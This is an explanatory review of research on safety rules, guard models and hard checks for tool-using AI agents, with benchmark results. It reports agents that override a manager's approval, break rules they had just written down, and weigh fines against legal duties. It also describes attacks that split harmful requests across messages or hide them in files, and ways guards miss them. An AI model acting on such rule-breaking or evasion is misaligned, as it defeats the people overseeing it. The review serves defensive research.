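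GPT-5 received a description of each agent and its tools, three example rules written by developers, and examples of risky tasks. It then wrote rules for each category of risk, and nobody corrected them before the test. The table compares GPT-5's rules with rules that developers wrote by hand. The percentages for the developers' rules come from separate runs and combine all risk categories.

| Agent | Rules by GPT-5 | Incidents in the GPT-5 test | Detected with GPT-5's rules | Detected with developers' rules |
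|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 25 | 557 | 84.6% | 95.6% |
| Simulated household robot | 20 | 149 | 96.0% | 100% |
| Uses a web browser | 25 | 44 | 88.6% | 93.6% |

GPT-5's rules were worse in all three settings, though good enough for first drafts. Once an incident was detected, GPT-5's remedy worked in 89% of cases for the robot and 85% for the browser. The rules for preventing a repeat worked about 90% of the time in all three settings.

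Some of GPT-5's rules were too specific. For example, a rule about putting a metal fork in a microwave may not cover other dangerous objects. Other rules were too abstract. A rule that a microwave may cause a fire hazard doesn't identify the dangerous action, and Xiao and colleagues warn that such a rule makes false alarms more likely.

The experiment doesn't show how many false alarms GPT-5's rules cause. Xiao and colleagues ran 50 safe household tasks, each chosen to resemble a dangerous one, such as microwaving a potato instead of a fork. They also ran 35 safe browser tasks. None of these set off a false alarm, but that test used only the developers' rules. The browser agent also failed 27 of its 35 tasks for other reasons, so many of those runs may have ended before a rule could interfere.

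The tasks in the main test also came from the same datasets as GPT-5's examples. An agent facing an unfamiliar tool has no such examples until it makes its own in the sandbox.

### Rules that are false about the tool

GPT-5 also wrote remedies that couldn't work, such as restoring a deleted file when the agent had no way to do so. Such a remedy is worse than useless, because an agent that believes it can undo a deletion may be less careful about deleting.

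If the agent wrongly believes that `move_file` fails when the destination exists, it will skip the check and lose February's report. It could easily have learned this from a mock that copied the official MCP file server. If it uses the official server but believes that `move_file` overwrites the existing file, it will ask a few unnecessary questions. A tester with little time should therefore start with claims that an action is safe.

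Li and colleagues report no test of whether ToolShield's rules are true. One way to add such a test is to separate a rule's factual claims from its instructions. "`move_file` overwrites any file at the destination" is a claim, and the harness can test it with two dummy files and one call. "Ask the user" is an instruction, so it can be unwise but not false. The harness can keep the test for each claim and rerun it whenever the tool changes.

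Some rules contain claims about people, which can't be tested by calling a function. One of Claude's published rules for the file tool includes the claim that "there is no legitimate reason to make syntactically valid content invalid". But programmers do this on purpose to check that their software reports errors properly. A reviewer can look for claims with words such as "never", "always" and "no legitimate reason", and try to think of a counterexample to each.

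### When the guard itself has holes

A rule written as code can be right about the tool and still be dangerous, because the program that enforces it may have security flaws of its own. Yang and colleagues designed EVOLVE with this in mind. It takes each new guard program through four stages:

1. **Generate.** A model reads the user's request and the agent's planned actions, and compares them with a library of known risks. It can add a new category if none fits. If it decides that a program would help, it writes a Python function that takes the request and the action as text and returns True for danger.
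2. **Reuse.** EVOLVE searches its library for programs about the same category of risk. A model picks the closest match and merges the new program into it, so that the library doesn't fill up with near-duplicates.
3. **Audit.** EVOLVE runs the program in isolation, and a model inspects it for ten common weaknesses. These include letting an attacker insert commands and writing secrets into a log.
4. **Refine.** If the program fails the audit, a model repairs it using the auditor's report. After three failed repairs, EVOLVE discards it. An optional step rewrites the agent's plan as well, for example by putting a phone on a table rather than in a microwave.

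Yang and colleagues tested EVOLVE on three benchmarks, R-Judge, ASSEBench and AgentHarm, where it had to decide whether an agent's behaviour or a request was safe. They ran it with four different underlying models. Its F1 score was between 0.87 and 0.92, and it beat the four rival systems in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Averaged over the models, its lead over the next-best system was 0.07 on R-Judge, 0.06 on ASSEBench and 0.26 on AgentHarm.

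Another experiment suggests the programs help mainly by reducing false alarms. Yang and colleagues froze one library and gave it to GPT-4o, whose accuracy on 252 records rose from 63% to 78%. Without the library, GPT-4o already caught about 98% of the unsafe cases but flagged many safe ones. However, EVOLVE had built the library while working through the same 252 records, so the gain on new cases could be smaller.

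The finding that matters most here concerns the programs themselves. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o, more than 20% of newly generated programs had vulnerabilities on average, and in one setting, GPT-4o's programs for smart devices, the share reached 50%. This happened even though the instructions listed the ten weaknesses and told the model to avoid them. Auditing and repair helped a great deal:

| Programs | Vulnerable before audit | Vulnerable after audit and repair |
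|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks, DeepSeek | 44.78% | 8.20% |
| Finance tasks, GPT-4o | 15.89% | 1.87% |

These figures come from a language model judge, and the evidence from running the programs may also be unreliable. The paper names Docker, which runs software in containers, as the default, but the published prompts for this stage all instruct a model to simulate the run. The paper doesn't make clear which method produced the benchmark results. There is little reason to simulate a short function that takes two pieces of text, since running it takes almost no compute.

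A program can also pass this audit and still be a poor guard. One of EVOLVE's published examples is meant to flag any move, copy or transfer to places such as a "public folder" or a "temporary folder", but it checks only the wording of the action. It would miss a salary list moved to a widely shared folder called `team` and flag a holiday photo moved to a public folder. Neither mistake is one of the ten weaknesses, so the program still needs to be tested on harmful and harmless cases, like any other rule.

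### Who should do the audit

EVOLVE's auditor is less independent than it sounds because the same underlying model writes, audits and repairs the programs, although in separate calls with different instructions.

The model catches most programs with flaws in their code. Four security researchers inspected 360 programs from before the repair stage and 360 from after it, without seeing the model's verdicts. They judged 86 of the programs from before repair vulnerable, and the model had missed 12 of these. They judged 26 of the programs from after repair vulnerable, and the model had missed 6. If EVOLVE discards every program that the model still flags, about 2% of those that reach the library would be vulnerable.

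The model was less reliable when the test included broader judgements. Four models agreed with human experts 80% to 83% of the time on 450 cases, which covered both program audits and final verdicts on whether an action was safe. Deciding whether someone may replace a ledger depends on facts about the company, unlike the narrow technical question of whether a path check has a hole.

The same model is least useful for finding missing rules. If it left overwriting out of the tests, it will probably leave it out of the audit too. Formal proof doesn't remove this problem. In *VeriGuard* (2025), a model writes both the guard's code and the constraints that the code must satisfy, and the system then tests and verifies the code. If the model misinterprets what the owner wants, it can put the same error in both, and the code will still pass verification.

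It is better to keep some tests away from the model that writes the rules. *NOMOS* (2026) describes an existing system that rewrites its guard code until the code passes tests based on model-written examples. The system's final score comes from separate tests that people wrote by hand. When no person has time, a second model can write the separate tests, and it may catch hazards that the first one missed, as Claude did with credentials. But two models can also miss the same hazards, much as the Android test generators mostly missed the same malware.

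A person can supply facts that neither model could find by testing the tool, for example that last night's export is worthless and last year's ledger is irreplaceable. Xiao and colleagues also recommend having people check and correct model-written rules. The time this takes depends on how many rules there are. Someone could read ToolShield's 68 printed rules in an hour, but EVOLVE accumulated 84 programs from one area of work, and code takes much longer to review.

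The owner's time is best saved for decisions that software can't make. For the file tool, the harness can test every claim about `move_file` and run the guard on awkward paths, and a second model can write the paired tasks. The owner then needs to read only the exemptions, the rules that block something outright, and any rule that the two models' verdicts differ on. The owner should also inspect a few randomly chosen rules that passed every check, before seeing the models' verdicts, as EVOLVE's reviewers did.

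## Putting the rules to work: in the agent's prompt or enforced from outside

Once the rule about overwriting has passed its checks, it has to take effect when the agent is about to move a file. ToolShield puts its whole rule list in the agent's prompt. A harness could instead retrieve only the rules relevant to the current task, or give the list to a guard model that reviews each action. It could also turn rules into hard checks, which are programs that block a call regardless of what the agent has concluded about it.

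| Method | Extra cost | What it can stop | If the agent ignores or misreads a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list in the prompt | The list's tokens in every model call | Any harm that the agent recognises from the rules | The action goes ahead |
| Retrieved rules | Fewer tokens, plus a search | The same, if the search finds the right rule | The action goes ahead |
| Guard model | Usually one more model call per step | Any harm that the guard recognises | The guard can still block the action, unless it makes the same mistake |
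| Hard check | Programming work, then very little per call | Violations that depend on facts a program can look up | The check blocks the action anyway |

### Rules in the prompt

The rule lists in Li and colleagues' study covered five tools and ranged from about 2,500 tokens for Seed-1.6 to 6,400 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent processes the list again at every step, but the harness makes no extra model calls. With a handful of tools, there is little reason to leave any rules out.

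At Claude's rate, an agent with 40 tools would have about 51,000 tokens of rules, which makes retrieval more attractive. But if the search misses a rule, the agent acts without it and nobody gets a warning. Split attacks make such misses more likely if the search relies on the wording of each message. Neither "Create a blank file named `ledger.xlsx`" nor "now put it in the finance folder" mentions overwriting. It is safer to load every rule about the file tool whenever the agent can call that tool, and to always keep general rules, such as the one about replacing files, in the prompt.

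Li and colleagues didn't test retrieval. The closest evidence comes from *S³* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026), which describes a separate guard agent that checks another agent's work at six stages, from reading the user's request to reading a tool's results. Before each call to the guard, a filter uses simple conditions to skip checks that can't apply. This cut guard calls from about 29 to 12 per task, and no attack succeeded with or without the filter. The filter selects checks rather than rules in a prompt, but the result suggests that selecting by the current stage and tool can save a lot of work without losing protection.

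### A guard model beside the agent

Li and colleagues also compared rules in the prompt with a guard, using 100 multi-turn attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The guard was a second copy of the same model that checked the agent's actions against a safety policy at every step.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | None |
| Guard model | 16% | $1.22 |
| Rules in the prompt | 15% | $0.66 |
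| Both | 7% | $1.86 |

The guard and the rules did equally well, since a difference of one attack is well within chance, but the rules cost about half as much. It's unclear from the paper whether the costs are per task or for all 100, so the ratios are more informative than the amounts. Adding the guard to the rules stopped eight more attacks, at about 17 times the cost per attack stopped. That could be worth paying for an agent with access to the company's accounts, but not for one that sorts meeting notes.

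Seven attacks got past both defences, compared with the three or so expected if the defences had failed independently. This suggests that they tend to miss the same attacks, which isn't surprising when one model plays both roles. A guard from another developer might miss fewer of the same attacks, but Li and colleagues didn't try one.

Some guards barely help. LlamaFirewall, a ready-made set of guards, lowered the attack success rate from 88% to 85% in the same experiment. Qu and colleagues found a similarly small drop, from 34.6% to 31.5%, on a different benchmark. Xiao and colleagues explain that LlamaFirewall mainly checks whether the agent is still following the user's instructions, so it can let through a harmful request that the agent carries out faithfully.

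*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison, using rules that depend on a call's details, such as a limit on the size of a transfer. Every forbidden call used a permitted tool, so a list of banned tools would not have stopped any of them. Without the rules, Claude Sonnet 5 made a forbidden call in 98.5% of the episodes meant to provoke one. The next table gives the results when the agent or a guard had the rules.

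| Who applied the rules | Forbidden call went through | Legitimate request blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, from its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Guard: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Guard: GPT-6-luna | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Guard: Qwen3-14B, trained for the job | 8.2% | 7.5% |

A guard can work better or worse than putting the rules in the agent's prompt. On a second, smaller set of tests, Haiku, acting as a guard, let through slightly more forbidden calls than the agent did, while the trained guard still did best. Training it took ten rounds of generated attacks, which is a lot of work for someone who has just connected one tool.

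Shang and colleagues kept only test cases that a program could judge definitively. If such a program exists and the facts it needs are available before the tool call, the owner doesn't have to accept an 8% error rate. The researchers recommend a guard model for rules that exist only in ordinary language.

### Rules that a program can enforce

Many rules are suitable for hard checks, but few are written specifically enough for a program to enforce. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give their coding agents. They found that 83% concerned file contents, single actions or sequences of actions. The rest concerned matters a program can't observe, such as reasoning or writing style. Only 26% of the observable rules named the exact commands and paths involved. For example, a program can't enforce "run the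 full test suite before committing" until it is given the command that runs the tests.

An agent that has explored a tool often knows the missing details, so ActPlane has the agent write the concrete check. In a test on 361 personal-assistant tasks, an agent wrote safety rules before each task and ActPlane enforced them, preventing 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without the rules. This result is the most direct evidence here that self-written rules can work as hard checks.

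ActPlane enforces its rules in the operating system because checks on tool calls can miss some actions. If the agent has a terminal as well as the file tool, it can overwrite February's report with the `mv` command without triggering a check on `move_file`. A script that the agent wrote earlier can do the same. ActPlane monitors file operations, network connections and new programs, whatever starts them. It added 1.9% to the running time of agents' tasks and up to 8.4% in a more demanding test. However, it can't monitor somebody else's server, so a file tool that runs remotely still needs a check on its calls.

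Enforcing rules from outside doesn't always work better than giving them to the agent as text. In Qu and colleagues' SHE, the system prompt and memory work as text, while the rule bank and tool policy can warn or block. With all the learned parts in place, the attack success rate was 5.5%. When the researchers swapped each part in turn for its original version, the rate rose most for the memory, to 7.7%, compared with 7.3% for the tool policy. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), a detailed prompt led to no violations in 384 runs, fewer than an executable guard allowed, while a concise prompt led to 27. But the detailed prompt and the guard also differed in how much policy information they supplied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement.

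### Whether agents act on what they know

Rules in a prompt work only if the agent applies them at the right moment. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured this with three tests built from the same 328 risky situations, using tools that a language model simulated:

- **Knowledge.** The model reads a general description, such as an agent deleting files to free up space without checking whether they matter, and has to answer whether this is risky.
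- **Identification.** The model reads the full log of the run in which this happened and answers the same question.
- **Execution.** The model takes over as the agent just before the risky action and has to continue safely.

The models passed the knowledge test more than 98% of the time, the identification test 78% of the time on average, and the execution test 13% of the time. Better general ability didn't clearly narrow the gap between identification and execution.

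The size of the gap should be interpreted with caution. The situations came from runs in which an agent had already done something risky, so 13% isn't a success rate for ordinary work. The right answer in the first two tests was always "yes", so a model that called everything risky would have passed both. The execution test counted only the top safety score as a pass. Even so, the same models that recognised most of the dangers in a log usually failed to avoid them when acting as agents.

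Tang and colleagues then tried two remedies, a prompt with safety guidelines and a verifier. The verifier is the same model, called separately to criticise each proposed action before the agent carries it out. An extra step first rewrites the log as a general description, because the models were better at judging general descriptions. The table shows how often four of the eight models passed the execution test, and the average for all eight.

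| Model | No remedy | Safety prompt | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 55% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 69% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 17% | 45% |
| Average of eight models | 14% | 45% | 69% |

The safety prompt helped a lot even though the models already knew about the dangers, so some of ToolShield's benefit may come from reminding the agent of what it already knows. The verifier helped more, without making the agents much less helpful. Claude's average helpfulness score was 1.45 out of 3 with the verifier and 1.52 with the safety prompt. Most of the gain came from a single round of criticism, which limits the extra computation needed.

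These models date from 2023 to early 2025, but newer ones also break rules they have read. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 open models in simulated workplaces where finishing the job meant overriding someone else's authority, such as a manager's approval. The harness kept prompting the agent to continue until it finished. Almost all the violations came after the agent had read the rule, and in most of the runs examined, it had written the rule down before breaking it. The agents also broke a rule more often when it appeared in a workplace document than when the user stated it. A rule list should therefore go into the agent's main instructions, not into a file it comes across while working.

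The wording of a rule also matters. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that attaching a financial penalty to a legal duty can lead an agent to weigh the fine against the benefit and break the law. The rule "Don't replace the ledger without approval" is probably safer without an estimate of what losing the ledger would cost.

### Advice compared with binding checks

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared advisory and binding versions of guards that predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. In the advisory version, the agent could ask for a prediction and could ignore the one it got. The binding version checked every eligible action and blocked those it predicted to be too risky, so the agent had to propose something else.

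On digital office tasks, the agents received these safety scores out of 100:

| Model | No prediction | Advisory | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

Advice made two models slightly safer and two slightly less safe. Binding checks improved all four models' safety scores, though GLM's score for completing tasks fell from 85.7 to 77.3. Results were worse on simulated household tasks, where binding checks raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed safely from 20% to 33% but lowered it for the other three models. With the checks, agents used 6.3 times as many tokens on the digital tasks as they did without predictions, and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

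The advisory version failed partly because agents requested a prediction in only 25% to 47% of the digital tasks. After getting one, they changed their next action about 90% of the time, but they corrected at most 20% of unsafe actions. An agent that mentions a rule and revises its plan may therefore be no safer, so a tester should count the losses a rule prevents, not how often the agent cites it.

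Zhao and colleagues also corrupted the binding predictions to see whether their content mattered. When Qwen received irrelevant text in place of the explanations, its safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety gains don't depend on the agent using a prediction faithfully. But the guard kept its original verdicts in this condition, so it still blocked the same kinds of action. Most likely, the blocking made the agent safer and the explanations helped it finish its work.

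Another condition reversed the guard's verdicts, so it blocked actions it had classified as safe and allowed those it had classified as risky. Qwen's safety score was even higher, at 90.1, but its completion score was only 13.7, and an agent that gets so little done has few chances to break a rule.

Finally, they replaced the predictions with real outcomes by first running each proposed action in a sandbox copy. Gemini's safety score rose to 82.4, ten points above its score with ordinary predictions, but Qwen's and GLM's barely changed. All three still had violations. Each sandbox run tested only one action, so it couldn't ensure that later decisions would be safe, and it could detect only what the available safety checks measured.

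A model-based guard can allow a dangerous action it has already blocked, as happened in one simulated household run. The agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulation didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the guard rated the risk at 0.45, below its limit of 0.7, and let the agent pour. A hard check for a live power strip would have blocked the second attempt as well.

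ToolShield's rules are also advice, but the agent gets them without having to request them, and someone can test them in advance. Such advice can work very well, as shown by the drop in attacks completed by Claude from 88% to 15%. Gemini 3 Flash still completed 57% of the attacks with its own rules, so the owner has to measure the effect on the model the agent will use. Where one mistake would do serious harm, a program should enforce the rule if possible.

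### What should happen after a block

S³ includes a set of hard checks. Before the agent makes a tool call, the guard agent runs a Python program that compares the call's name and inputs with a list of rules. The program returns either "allow" or "recover". The guard's instructions forbid it to override the result, and if the program crashes, the guard has to report the failure instead of guessing.

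A language model could also ignore the guard's instructions, although in a separate test the guard's decisions matched the original program's every time. A harness that runs the program directly would remove this risk and save a model call.

Xiao and colleagues tested S³ on simulated household tasks. In one test, they swapped the agent's chosen tool call for a dangerous one. The dangerous action succeeded in 58% of runs without a guard and in 2% with only the hard checks. In another test, they changed the environment directly, so that something went wrong even though the agent had chosen a safe call. Because no call broke a rule, the same checks were useless, and the attack succeeded in 98% of runs. The researchers caution that their rules closely matched the dangers in the benchmark, so the checks would probably miss more in unfamiliar situations.

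The full system stopped every attack of all six kinds. Each task combined a legitimate job with a dangerous one. When S³ only blocked the dangerous part, the whole task often failed, and agents safely completed the legitimate part in at most 15% of runs for any kind of attack. With a recovery step, which removes the dangerous part and tells the agent to continue with the rest, they did so in at least 98%. Recovery needed more guard calls.

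For the file tool, the check should return a message such as "`archive/report.docx` already exists. Ask the user whether to replace it or use another name." An agent that sees only "permission denied" may try to put the file there another way, such as with `write_file`. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan, and a program verifies it against the rules before the first tool call. If the system later blocks an action, the plan gives the agent a safe way to continue. Soteria completed 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternatives on average, with no violations of the stated rules.

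*MENTOR* (2026) can either send the verdict to the agent as text or change the agent's next-token probabilities to steer it away from a forbidden call. The second method needs control over how the model generates text, which a company that rents its model may not have.

### Choosing for the file tool

A rule can become a hard check if a program can look up every fact it depends on before the call. The rules for the file tool divide like this:

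| Rule | What a program can look up | Where to put the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before replacing a file outside `exports/nightly` | The real path and whether a file is there | Hard check on `move_file` and `write_file` |
| Never create a public link to a payroll file | The file's real path | Hard check on `share_link` |
| Never publish payroll data copied into another file | Which files the agent has read and written | Hard check that keeps a history, or a question to the user |
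| Don't help anyone mislead the auditors | Nothing that settles the matter | Prompt, with a guard model if the stakes are high |

The third rule needs a record of the agent's earlier calls because the copying and the publishing are separate calls. A simple version would require approval for any public link once the agent has opened a payroll file. This would sometimes interrupt harmless work, but it doesn't rely on a model to recognise salaries in a file whose name doesn't suggest them.

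A rule that becomes a hard check should usually stay in the prompt too. An agent that knows about the overwriting can choose an unused name at the start, so the check rarely has to reject a call. If the prompt and the check conflict, the agent will keep proposing calls that the check rejects, so the owner should change them together.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends letting low-risk actions run automatically, blocking unacceptable ones with fixed rules, and sending uncertain ones to a person. For the file tool, a move to an unused path would run automatically, a fixed rule would block a public link to the payroll folder, and a person would decide whether to allow a move onto an existing report.

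Questions work only if they are rare and the user can answer them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) warns that frequent requests lead people to approve without thinking, and that users often don't know which files are sensitive. The question should therefore include the facts the check found, such as when someone last changed the old report and whether a backup exists.

A coworker might save a file between the check and the move. Xiao and colleagues suggest repeating the check immediately before the action, or combining the two into a single step. If the file server offers a move that fails when the destination is taken, the harness should use it for every move outside `exports/nightly` unless the user has approved a replacement.

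## Measuring how much protection the rules give

To measure ToolShield's protection, Li and colleagues built MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark of 365 harmful tasks for five tools. It has 140 tasks for the browser, 70 each for the terminal, the file tool and a PostgreSQL database, and 15 for Notion. Most tasks began as single requests in earlier safety benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split each one over an average of 3.19 messages, and the researchers read every result to check that it still led to the same harm. In about 70% of the split versions, an extra step hides the harmful part, for example in a file that the agent has to open. The rest divide the task into pieces that each look harmless.

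GPT-4.1 classified every run from its log as a completed task, a refusal or a technical failure. Only completed tasks count towards the attack success rate. Human reviewers checked 309 runs that GPT-4.1 had classified as completed and agreed with the classification in 289 (93.5%).

GPT-4.1 rarely marks a run as a success when it wasn't one. But the reviewers didn't check any runs it marked as refused or failed, so nobody knows how many successes it missed. This matters more once the agent has rules, because most of Claude's runs then count as refusals. A run counts as a refusal if the agent refuses at any point in the conversation, so an agent that did the damage in its second message and objected in its third might count as safe.

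### Results for six models

Each model wrote its own rules and then faced all 365 split attacks. These are the attack success rates from the full results table:

| Model | Without rules | With rules | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 21.9% | 49.9 | 69% |
| Seed-1.6 | 73.2% | 35.6% | 37.5 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.9% | 55.1% | 29.9 | 35% |
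| Qwen3-Coder | 78.1% | 54.2% | 23.8 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.9% | 59.7% | 19.2 | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.7% | 21.1% | 18.6 | 47% |
| Average | 71.1% | 41.3% | 29.8 | 42% |

(The paper's prose gives 51% for GPT-5.2 and 88.57% for DeepSeek without rules, but those are their rates on the file tool alone.)

The 30% reduction in the paper's abstract is a fall of 30 percentage points. Out of 100 attacks, the average agent completed 71 without rules and 41 with them, which is 42% fewer. The distinction matters when comparing models. Gemini and GPT-5.2 improved by almost the same number of points, but far fewer attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 without rules. Its rules stopped nearly half of those attacks, while Gemini's stopped a quarter.

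Even GPT-5.2's fall in attack success rate is well outside the margin of error of about 7 points. Each model's refusal rate also rose by about as much as its attack success rate fell, or more, which suggests that the agents weren't just malfunctioning more often.

Without rules, splitting the tasks raised the average attack success rate by 16 points, from 55% for one-message requests. With rules, every model had a lower success rate on split attacks than it had on one-message attacks without rules, although the difference for Qwen3-Coder was less than a point. Rules also helped against one-message attacks, lowering Claude's rate from 44.7% to 9.6%.

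### The file tool is the weak spot

Averaging the six models' results for each tool shows where the protection is thinnest:

| Tool | Without rules | With rules | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool | 78.8% | 56.0% | 22.9 |
| Browser | 65.2% | 39.8% | 25.5 |
| Notion | 64.4% | 37.8% | 26.7 |
| PostgreSQL | 76.7% | 38.8% | 37.9 |
| Terminal | 71.0% | 32.9% | 38.1 |

With rules, the file tool had the highest attack success rate for every one of the six models. Gemini's rate fell only from 82.9% to 75.7%, a difference of five tasks out of 70, which could be chance. (The Notion figures are also shaky, because each of its 15 tasks is worth almost 7 points.)

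Li and colleagues credit the good results for the terminal and PostgreSQL to clear documentation, which helps agents write precise rules. That can't be the whole explanation, since they also describe the file tool's specifications as clear. A more likely reason is that many dangerous database and terminal commands can be recognized from the command itself. Dropping a table always destroys data, whereas writing a forged invoice to a file takes the same call as writing meeting notes. To judge a file write, the agent has to consider the contents, the destination and who needs the old version, and a short rule can't cover much of that in advance.

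### Comparisons on a smaller set of attacks

Li and colleagues ran most of their other experiments on 100 of the split tasks. On these, ToolShield did better than LlamaFirewall and the condition without sandbox testing, and it matched a guard model at about half the cost. Giving the agent a description of the researchers' attack categories, with examples, helped less than ToolShield's rules, probably because the agent had to work out which of its tool calls fitted an abstract pattern.

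These comparisons are useful for ranking defences, but they exaggerate how much Claude benefits. The smaller set appears to hold 25 tasks for each tool except Notion. Based on its results on the full benchmark, Claude would be expected to complete about 76% of such a set without rules, but it completed 88%. Gemini completed 81%, close to the 80% expected from its full results. With rules, Claude's completion rate fell by 73 points on the smaller set (from 88% to 15%), compared with 50 points on the full benchmark (from 71.8% to 21.9%). The fall on the full benchmark is therefore the better single figure for Claude.

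Random variation between runs doesn't explain the discrepancy. Li and colleagues repeated the 100 attacks three times with a setting that makes the model's output more varied. Attacks on Claude succeeded an average of 88.0% of the time without rules and 16.7% with them, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 2.6 points.

The ToolShield paper reports repeating the attacks, but not the exploration that produced the rules. If Claude tested the same tools again, it would probably write somewhat different test cases and produce a different list of rules. A hazard that appears in 1% of tests could easily be in one list and not the next, so the true variation in ToolShield's results is larger than these figures show.

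### Borrowed rules and what they cost

Rules written by one model can protect another. Rules from any of the models tested lowered the success rate of split attacks on Claude by 63 to 73 points. Claude's rules lowered the success rate of one-message attacks on Gemini by 58 points, slightly more than the 53 points from Gemini's own rules.

The weaker models had more trouble defending against split attacks. Claude's rules lowered the attack success rate by an average of 41 points across the models using them. That average appears to cover Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-Coder. If it does, Claude's own 73-point drop means the other two averaged only about 25 points, and Gemini's own rules had already lowered the rate by 24. An agent's ability to apply a rule partway through a long conversation therefore seems to matter more than which model wrote the rule. A company with a strong agent can save money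 by using rules written by a cheaper model, but better rules may do little to protect a weak agent.

The savings are small in absolute terms. Li and colleagues put the average cost per rule at $0.16 for Gemini, $0.19 for Seed-1.6, $0.32 for Qwen3-Coder and $1.06 for Claude, but they seem to have divided by the number of tests, since the total was $338 for 706 tests. If so, Claude's whole list for five tools cost about $205. Most of the money goes on running the tests, so an owner can save by removing near-duplicates.

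### Attacks by outsiders

The same team designed ToolShield's practice attacks and the benchmark, and both rely on splitting a harmful request over several messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gained the most from its rules, has a further advantage because it wrote both its own practice tests and the benchmark's split versions. To check the benchmark, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder split 100 tasks instead. Agents completed slightly fewer of these, but only agents without rules were compared, so the check doesn't show whether ToolShield had learned the benchmark's style.

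In one trial, four outside experts in attacking AI systems each took 25 harmful tasks from existing benchmarks and split each one by hand. They hadn't seen the researchers' attack categories or examples, and their only instruction was to make the attacks succeed. Claude completed 39% of the original requests and 93% of the experts' versions. With ToolShield's rules, it completed 18% of the experts' versions.

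This is strong evidence that Claude's rules work against more than one style of splitting. The rules also worked when a model stretched attacks to ten messages, cutting the attacks' success rate from 58.6% to 11.5%. But the trial covered only Claude, and the harmful goals came from published benchmarks. The experts might have found gaps if they had chosen their own goals for a particular company's files.

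### What other teams found

Two later papers compared their own defences with ToolShield. Both tested it on MT-AgentRisk with fairly small open models, and they got quite different results.

*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* presents DART, which monitors a model's internal activity and adds a warning when a conversation moves towards harm. The researchers gave ToolShield's published rules to six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The average attack success rate fell from 84% to 55%, nearly the 30-point drop that Li and colleagues reported. The share of harmless conversations that ended without a refusal fell only from 93% to 91%.

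The agreement is encouraging, but this team used a different measure, counting an attack as successful if the agent's final reply wasn't a refusal. That includes cases where the agent tried to cause harm and failed, and leaves out cases where it caused harm and then refused. DART itself did better, reaching 25%, but it led to more refusals in harmless conversations. It also needs access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents its model usually lacks.

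The second comparison is less favourable. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, present ReDiR, which trains an extra component to steer the model away from harmful actions. They counted an attack as successful once the harm had occurred, even if the agent refused later, which is a better definition. ToolShield's rules had a smaller effect on their three models:

| Model | Without rules | With ToolShield's rules |
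|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.2% | 54.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.2% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.8% | 50.7% |

The average fall was 13 points, less than half of what Li and colleagues found. However, Dai and colleagues built the rules only from file tasks, so that every defence had the same starting material. ToolShield is meant to explore each new tool, so most of this test measures how well rules for one tool protect the others. Those rules gave some protection, as attacks outside the file tool fell by 7 to 15 points.

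The restriction doesn't explain the weak results on the file tool, where the attack success rate fell by 9 points for Qwen, 24 for Ministral and 19 for Gemma, even though 55 of the 70 tasks were available when the researchers built the rules. Small models seem to have trouble using such rules, as the transfer experiment suggests.

Dai and colleagues also tested the rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places hostile instructions in tool results. The rules made little difference. The attack success rate fell from 20.7% to 15.5% for Qwen and from 17.1% to 13.7% for Ministral, and rose slightly for Gemma. This is unsurprising because none of ToolShield's published rules covers hostile instructions in tool results.

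Measuring only refusals can miss a loss of usefulness. None of the defended agents refused any of 50 harmless tasks in a separate test of ToolShield, but on AgentDojo, Ministral completed 41.2% of its legitimate tasks with the rules, compared with 56.7% without them. An agent can fail a task without refusing it, for example by losing track of the task when its prompt grows longer.

### Accidents, newer models and attackers who adapt

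All 365 tasks in MT-AgentRisk are harmful requests, so the results give little evidence about accidents during honest work. An agent can be good at resisting harmful requests but bad at avoiding accidents. In LPS-Bench, a benchmark of long tasks by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted safely in 95.8% of cases with a hostile user but in only 5.9% of those where an honest user had left out an important detail. One such user asks the agent to book theatre tickets with "the card we used last time". The account holds several cards, so a careful agent would ask which one, but many agents guess.

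The 5.9% figure may be too low, since Claude was safe 60% of the time when the researchers reran ten cases of this kind. But the weakness is still widespread. The 13 models tested averaged 7.4%, and 10 of them had their lowest overall safety rate on file tasks. Telling agents to stop and ask when a request was unclear helped some models much more than others.

None of the published results for ToolShield includes a set of honest tasks with hidden hazards, so its effect on such accidents is unknown.

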